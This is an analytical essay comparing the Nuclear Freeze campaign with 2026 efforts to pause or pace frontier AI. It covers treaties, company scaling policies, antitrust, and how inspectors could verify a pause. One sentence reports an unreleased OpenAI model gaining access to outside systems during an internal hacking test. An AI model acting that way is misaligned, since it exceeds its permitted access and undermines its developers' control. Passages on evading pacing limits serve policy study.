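PauseAI, an activist group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models. Companies could still build powerful but narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer. The group wants a treaty because a company or country that stops alone expects to fall behind those that continue.

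In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The statement did not explain how to tell that a system was about to become superintelligent, which a government would need to know to enforce the ban.

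At the Stop the AI Race march in July 2026, marchers asked the head of each major AI company to promise to pause if all the other major developers credibly did so. The request was clever because this promise, too, is a conditional commitment. A company that made it would give up nothing until everyone else had agreed, so it could not refuse for fear of handing the lead to a careless rival. It could still refuse because it doubted that anyone could confirm the others had stopped, or because it wanted to continue even if they had.

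Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Pause advocates object that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied before he heard the Sirens. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and led the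 rewrite, acknowledged that the company was responsible for that impression.

The change also damaged the credibility of other companies' promises. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had invented the scaling policy, and if it could not keep its promise to pause, there was little reason to expect its competitors to keep theirs.

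The objection that scaling policies make the race respectable is harder to test. Christiano expected the policies to lead to regulation, and to some extent they did. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund credit these frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws adopted the part that companies found easiest, requiring developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A pause advocate could reasonably complain that the laws still left it to companies whether to stop. That doesn't show that legislators would have passed a pause if scaling policies had never existed. The 2023 letter had called for one without success before there were any such policies to distract from it.

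### The case for continuing under conditions

A company can adopt a conditional commitment without waiting for anyone else, and defenders of scaling policies can cite results. Anthropic reports that having to meet its own standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. PauseAI's proposed treaty would do far more if governments signed it, but so far it has not changed how any company trains a model.

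The main argument against pausing alone, as Anthropic makes it, is that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also doesn't apply to what PauseAI and the marchers are asking for, which is that everyone stop together. It supports continuing only while a joint pause is out of reach, and the companies have some influence over whether it is. Williams and Freund pointed out in March that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong regulation.

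Some researchers think that even a joint pause would hurt safety work. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that researchers learn to make AI safe by trying their methods on capable models and correcting what goes wrong. Without better models, she expected them to fall back on theory. She also worried that computing power would accumulate during a pause and make progress dangerously sudden once it ended. The first argument was fairly strong in 2023, when chatbots could do little by themselves, but it is weaker now. Researchers would have enough to study for quite some time during a pause in 2026, because current models can work for days without supervision and nobody fully understands them.

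Amodei's more ambitious reason for staying at the frontier is what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Pause advocates think the speedup is the larger effect. Neither side can measure the speedup well, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

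Amodei also thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. He welcomed the two governments' decision in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, doubts that this would provide enough time. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States does not have a lead of many years, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show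 China that it is serious, and then negotiate very hard for a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's plan begins with the United States pausing alone, which the companies say would be dangerous. But an American lead of several months would allow a short pause, and the United States could end it if China did not respond. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety will take. Amodei's plan might be enough if developers could learn to control superintelligent AI with a year or two of extra work, but if they need ten years, the United States cannot get that much time by itself.

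### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the means to arrange a pause but did not call for one. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

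The next month, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its unreleased models had gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

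This is probably the best evidence that a scaling policy can affect what a company does. OpenAI had written in advance that a model this capable would need safeguards during development, and when one came close, it delayed a major training run. But it was also preparing a new version of its framework, and was working out what the Critical level required while it already had a model at that level, much as critics had feared in 2025.

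On September 12 Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic took the first step immediately. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with his call to slow down, according to commentator Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

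Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous model even before its release. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights. He said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic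 also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news and that the company had been facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates.

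The next day Lifland published an estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, though he thought the model behind it slightly understated the effect. Anthropic was delaying one training run but continuing its research, so its staff and existing models could keep finding improvements for the run to use later.

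The estimate shows that a company can slow the field only a little by postponing a single step. Amodei had justified the delay as time to secure and align one model, though, and six weeks might be very useful for that.

A waiting period would do more. Amodei proposed that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because every new generation of models has to wait, but it is no larger because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei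 had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". By this estimate, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different limit, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that scored better than a fixed level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover thought this would help but that developers could cheat (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). For example, a company could presumably stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, because it would score badly on ordinary text. They preferred to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

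### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk violating American antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. A good motive is not normally a defense. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the suit treats the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement.

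The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can endorse the same idea in public without making one, and Anthropic chose its November delay by itself. The July marchers asked each company to commit to stop if its rivals did. That promise would be more vulnerable to a lawsuit, as would a common limit on perplexity.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about it in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause ordered by Congress would not raise the same antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. PauseAI has wanted governments to impose a pause since 2023. By November Amodei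 was also asking for legislation, but he wanted it to set the pace of development, not stop it.

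## How far the Freeze resembles an AI pause

In the fall of 2026, some opponents of advanced AI took the Freeze as their model. Lovely argued in *Freeze AI!* (2026) that people who want to stop the race among AI companies don't have to invent a new kind of politics. In Lovely's view, Forsberg's proposal won over the public because it was simple, ambitious and bilateral, and it brought together people who agreed on little else, from radical pacifists to retired admirals and balanced-budget hawks.

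Irreplaceable, an American advocacy group, called for a national walkout on October 20. Its appeal, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that experts thought a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." But relations between the two governments got worse for more than a year after the rally, and they did not sign the INF treaty until 1987.

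Conservatives made the comparison too. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the Freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." This is unfair to Forsberg, who had a detailed argument about accurate missiles and the pressure to launch on warning. But the campaign never got its freeze, and a skeptic could reasonably ask why anyone would copy it.

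Other writers prefer different nuclear precedents. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits SALT with helping to slow the arms race and building trust through remote monitoring. ControlAI campaigns to ban superintelligence, so its praise for treaties that Forsberg rejected is odd. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that the United Nations secretary-general had proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman had suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both agencies inspect an industry that continues to operate. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

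### An estimate of what protest achieved

A participant in several AI protests studied the Freeze's influence to learn whether such protests could work. The study, posted on an online forum, estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points.

Each figure is the difference between two guesses, the chance of the event with the protests and the chance without them. The author made these guesses after a few hours of reading on each of six cases, which also included Germany's closure of its nuclear power plants. An earlier version subtracted the chance without protests from 100 percent, until a reader pointed out that an event was not certain beforehand just because it happened. If Reagan's shift had a 60 percent chance with the protests and a 30 percent chance without them,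 the protests' estimated effect would be 70 percentage points under the old method and 30 under the new one.

The study also gets the order of events wrong. It says Reagan went from accusing protesters of being Soviet dupes to telling them "I'm with you", but he said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and made his charge about foreign agents that November. He also moved only toward talks and reductions, never toward a freeze. The true figure could still be between 20 and 40 points, but the estimate is one person's impression and adds little to the White House memos and the interviews with officials.

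### Stopping together

Forsberg's demand closely resembles the promise that marchers asked AI companies to make in July 2026, to pause if all the others did. Because both proposals apply to all sides, supporters can answer the charge that they amount to surrender. Both also let ordinary people take part in an argument that specialists had dominated. Most voters can have an opinion on whether all the companies should stop, even though few can judge whether a model has doubled the pace of AI research.

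The new campaign's schedule also resembles the Freeze's. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for building a base in 2026 from anger over data centers, electric bills and layoffs, assembling a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028, and winning federal legislation in 2029. Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned about four years of work, with electoral politics last. Such a plan made sense for nuclear weapons because they developed slowly. The Trident II, for example, did not enter service until 1990. AI companies release better models every few months, so a freeze that began in 2030 would preserve a very different technology from the one people are protesting now.

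The demand for an AI pause has already begun to soften. Irreplaceable's petition calls for a freeze now, but its plan asks politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". Something similar happened with the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium" in the usual sense. The people who endorsed the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution differed just as much in what they wanted.

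It is also harder to say what an AI pause would stop. A warhead in storage does not help design the next one, but a company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. If a pause applied only to releases, much of the race could continue inside the companies.

### Whether limits make building respectable

Forsberg complained that SALT gave official approval to the next generation of weapons, and pause advocates make much the same complaint about scaling policies. The digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with similar suspicion when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group shares the executives' alarm about the technology but doesn't trust them to deal with it.

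The charge that limits make building respectable is stronger against AI companies' scaling policies than it was against SALT, because a company can rewrite its own policy, while neither superpower could change a SALT ceiling without the other's consent. But demands for a halt can also make building respectable, as the Freeze did for House members who voted for both it and the MX missile. An executive who endorses a slowdown in general terms while training larger models benefits in much the same way.

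### Experts on both sides

The best-known experts behind the Freeze, such as Colby, Warnke and York, had left government, while many of the AI experts who want to slow down still work for AI companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signers of the July letter included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Irreplaceable quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

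Current employees of AI companies know better than any former official what a pause would have to cover and how a company might evade it, but they also have more to lose by speaking out.

Experts in 1982 disagreed about the risk of war, but they all knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that pause advocates fear most, so AI experts disagree about whether it could happen. This disagreement makes it harder for pause advocates to persuade a legislature with expert opinion.

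### Broad support and the data center votes

Polls show wide support for caution about AI. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that voters in both states also preferred such measures to winning the AI race. By contrast, support for the Freeze fell sharply when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage. Voters may be less afraid of falling behind in AI than in nuclear weapons, though "safety measures" can mean much less than a pause.

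Few people have campaigned for an AI pause so far. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a London march of about 300 people in February 2026 as the largest protest ever devoted only to AI's risks. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says that only a little more than 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington against superintelligence. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* reports that PauseAI had raised only $600,000 since 2023, and that a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group but could not act without public support. The Freeze was also tiny two years before the Central Park rally, so these numbers don't show how large the AI movement could become.

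Many more people have joined local fights. The Miami Herald described an evangelical pastor in Texas who worried about AI companions, a musician in Idaho who objected to AI's use of copyrighted songs, and two Indiana farmers who feared that a data center would drain their water. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has endorsers as varied as the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. The range of people and groups involved resembles that of the Freeze coalition.

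On the surface, the data center ballots of November 3, 2026, resemble the Freeze referendums of 1982. Before the election, *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot* (Brown 2026) reported that 65 percent of people in a recent poll opposed building an AI data center in their own community. According to Political Wire, CNBC eventually counted 41 measures in ten states, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B.

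But voters were mostly not deciding whether to pause AI. Opponents of data centers talked about utility bills and water and air pollution, and *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers 2026) presents the movement as a new direction for climate action. Someone who votes against a data center for these reasons may have no objection to a more capable model trained elsewhere. PauseAI says it is not against AI in general, and gave this reason when it asked for a change to the title of Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

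The 1982 measures were directly about a halt but required only a message to Washington. The 2026 measures covered far fewer people and did not mention a halt, but they could stop construction. A company that loses in one town can usually build in another, though expansion will become slower and more expensive if enough towns refuse.

### Two governments or many developers

Only two governments had to agree to the Freeze, while an AI pause would have to bind many companies in several countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, though, and each government can make law for all its companies at once, which narrows the difference. AI was already among the subjects of President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

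Even nuclear diplomacy no longer works between two governments alone. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the treaty methods of the superpower era are unlikely to work among three nuclear peers, but that there is more room for agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The Harvard group of 1983 would have recognized this approach of starting where neither side has much of a lead to protect.

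The number of developers matters more when companies publish their models' weights, because governments cannot recall the copies by treaty, a problem that a freeze on warheads did not have.

### A race with a leader

Campaigners could call the Freeze fair because the superpowers were roughly equal. The United States leads China in AI by months and has a larger lead in the supply of advanced chips. The closer precedent is therefore President Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal, which the Soviet Union refused because it was behind.

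Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement to pace AI that would keep it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. This fits Gerard Smith's view that leverage comes mainly from what a country could still do. But Chinese leaders might also take the threat as proof that Washington wanted to keep them behind.

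Being behind may also matter more in AI. Garwin pointed out that extra warheads added little once a country had enough for an attack. But if AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow quickly. Nobody knows whether it would, but a government that believes it would will find it hard to accept being behind.

### A product as well as a danger

Forsberg's hardest cases were the few items that had other uses, such as fighter-bombers, naval reactor fuel and space rockets. Nearly everything in AI is a hard case, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer a customer's question.

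Commercial use also changes who would lose money from a halt. Freeze campaigners could promise that governments would save money. Under an AI pause, customers could keep the models they had, but investors have paid for data centers partly because they expect better models. The industry therefore has a strong reason to lobby against a pause, and many people who like its products will want better versions. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* answers them by quoting two Cold War physicians, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Evgeni Chazov: "When racing toward a precipice, it is progress to stop."

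### How inspectors could monitor a pause

Under an AI pause, each government would have to be confident that the other was not secretly training a better model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the 1963 test ban talks, where the two sides differed over a single number. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, and argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research.

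Chips are probably the best place to start verifying an AI pause. A frontier model needs thousands of specialized chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, then visit data centers to confirm it was still there. This nearly reverses the order of difficulty in verifying a nuclear freeze, because a leading chip factory would be hard to hide, while a small workshop could assemble warheads. The weak point is the chips companies have already bought, some of which smugglers have taken across borders. Duckett had a similar worry in 1982 about the Soviet stock of fissile material.

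Electricity use is another clue. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest data centers from satellite pictures and building permits. How much this would help depends on the size of the training run. The figures in the table are calculated for a 100-day run on Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Each chip does about 400 trillion operations a second in practice and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

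| Arithmetic operations in the run | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 |

A site that draws 400 megawatts is very hard to hide, but one that draws 4 megawatts could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. Outside estimates imply that GPT-4's training, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, drew only 8 megawatts, and newer chips need less power for the same work. Power monitoring could therefore catch a training run at today's frontier, but a treaty with a much lower limit would have to rely on counting chips.

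Neither method shows what the chips are doing. Data centers would go on serving customers during a pause, so inspectors would have to tell banned work from permitted work in the same building, as inspectors did at Votkinsk. They would need to go inside, study how the chips exchange data, and rerun random samples of the recorded work to check that the results match. Companies would worry that inspections could expose their models' weights, much as Colby expected Lockheed to worry about letting in Soviet colonels.

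Developers could also report their training runs. The European Union's AI Act already requires them to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A dishonest company could hide a run, but its employees would know, and the July letter suggests that some might disclose it. Governments could rely much less on employees coming forward in China, as was true in the Soviet Union.

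### Whether a total halt is easier to check

Warnke thought a complete test ban would be easier to check than a limit on the size of tests. The equivalent for AI would be to close every large data center, which satellites could confirm fairly well. Hardly anyone proposes this, because it would take away services that more than a billion people use. A ban on all training would not work either, because universities and hospitals routinely train small models. Any realistic AI pause therefore needs a threshold.

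Some thresholds are much easier to check than others. If a treaty banned all pretraining at registered large data centers, inspectors would mostly have to check whether any was happening, as they would with explosions under a complete test ban. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect. During it, the model produces huge numbers of answers for a program to score, so much of the work looks like ordinary service to customers. Scher concedes that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

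A limit on the number of operations is harder to enforce, because a company could split a training run into parts and report each separately. The capability thresholds in scaling policies are the hardest to check, because testers often cannot tell what a model could help someone do, and they can test it only after the company has trained it. Warnke's argument therefore supports a pause over the companies' own policies, though less strongly than it supported a complete test ban.

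### Progress on frozen hardware

A weapons designer under a complete test ban could draw up a new warhead but not prove that it worked. AI researchers can try many ideas on small models, so they would keep finding better methods even if all chip purchases stopped.

Suppose better methods triple the value of each operation every year. After five years, a run would be worth 243 times as much as one of the same size at the start. To keep capabilities where they were, a treaty that began with a limit of 10^24 operations would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21. Inspectors could not enforce that limit, because a single H100 could reach it in about four months.

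This progress also means that small violations of an AI pause would matter more over time. A hundred hidden warheads would have mattered no more after five years of a nuclear freeze than at the start. A thousand hidden chips might matter little at first, because existing models would be better than anything those chips could train. After five years of the same progress, the thousand chips could do what 243,000 could do at the start.

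Progress would probably slow during a pause, because some methods can be shown to work only at large scale. Scher would slow it further by restricting research, but a government would then have to police ideas and small experiments, which is more intrusive than anything Forsberg proposed. Her freeze of five or ten years is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI pause could last. A shorter pause might still be worthwhile, depending on how much safer researchers could make AI before the pause became less effective.

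### Lessons that carry over

Governments can avoid the lack of technical studies that Garwin complained of in 1982 by funding technical work before they agree on a pause. They could set up a register of chips, hold trial inspections at willing data centers, and develop ways to check a training record without exposing the weights. A slowdown or a ceiling would need the same tools, so people who disagree about a pause could still support this work.

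Legislators would probably also soften a pause, as Congress softened the Freeze. A bill that named the banned activity, the sites and the starting date would attract fewer sponsors, but members who voted for it would find it harder to vote for larger models as well.

Forsberg's warning that talks calm the public also applies to AI. A company's six-week delay, or a summit with AI on the agenda, could reassure people without slowing AI development much.

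The campaign's clearest success was the testing moratorium that Congress imposed in 1992. Congress has more direct power over AI than it had over the nuclear balance, because many of the leading companies are American. Irreplaceable's appeal links to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. An American law would not bind China, so it would lack the reciprocity that made the Freeze popular. The 1992 law made an exception in case another country tested, and an AI law could similarly let American companies resume if a foreign developer trained a model above a stated limit. That exception would work only if someone could detect the foreign model, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.
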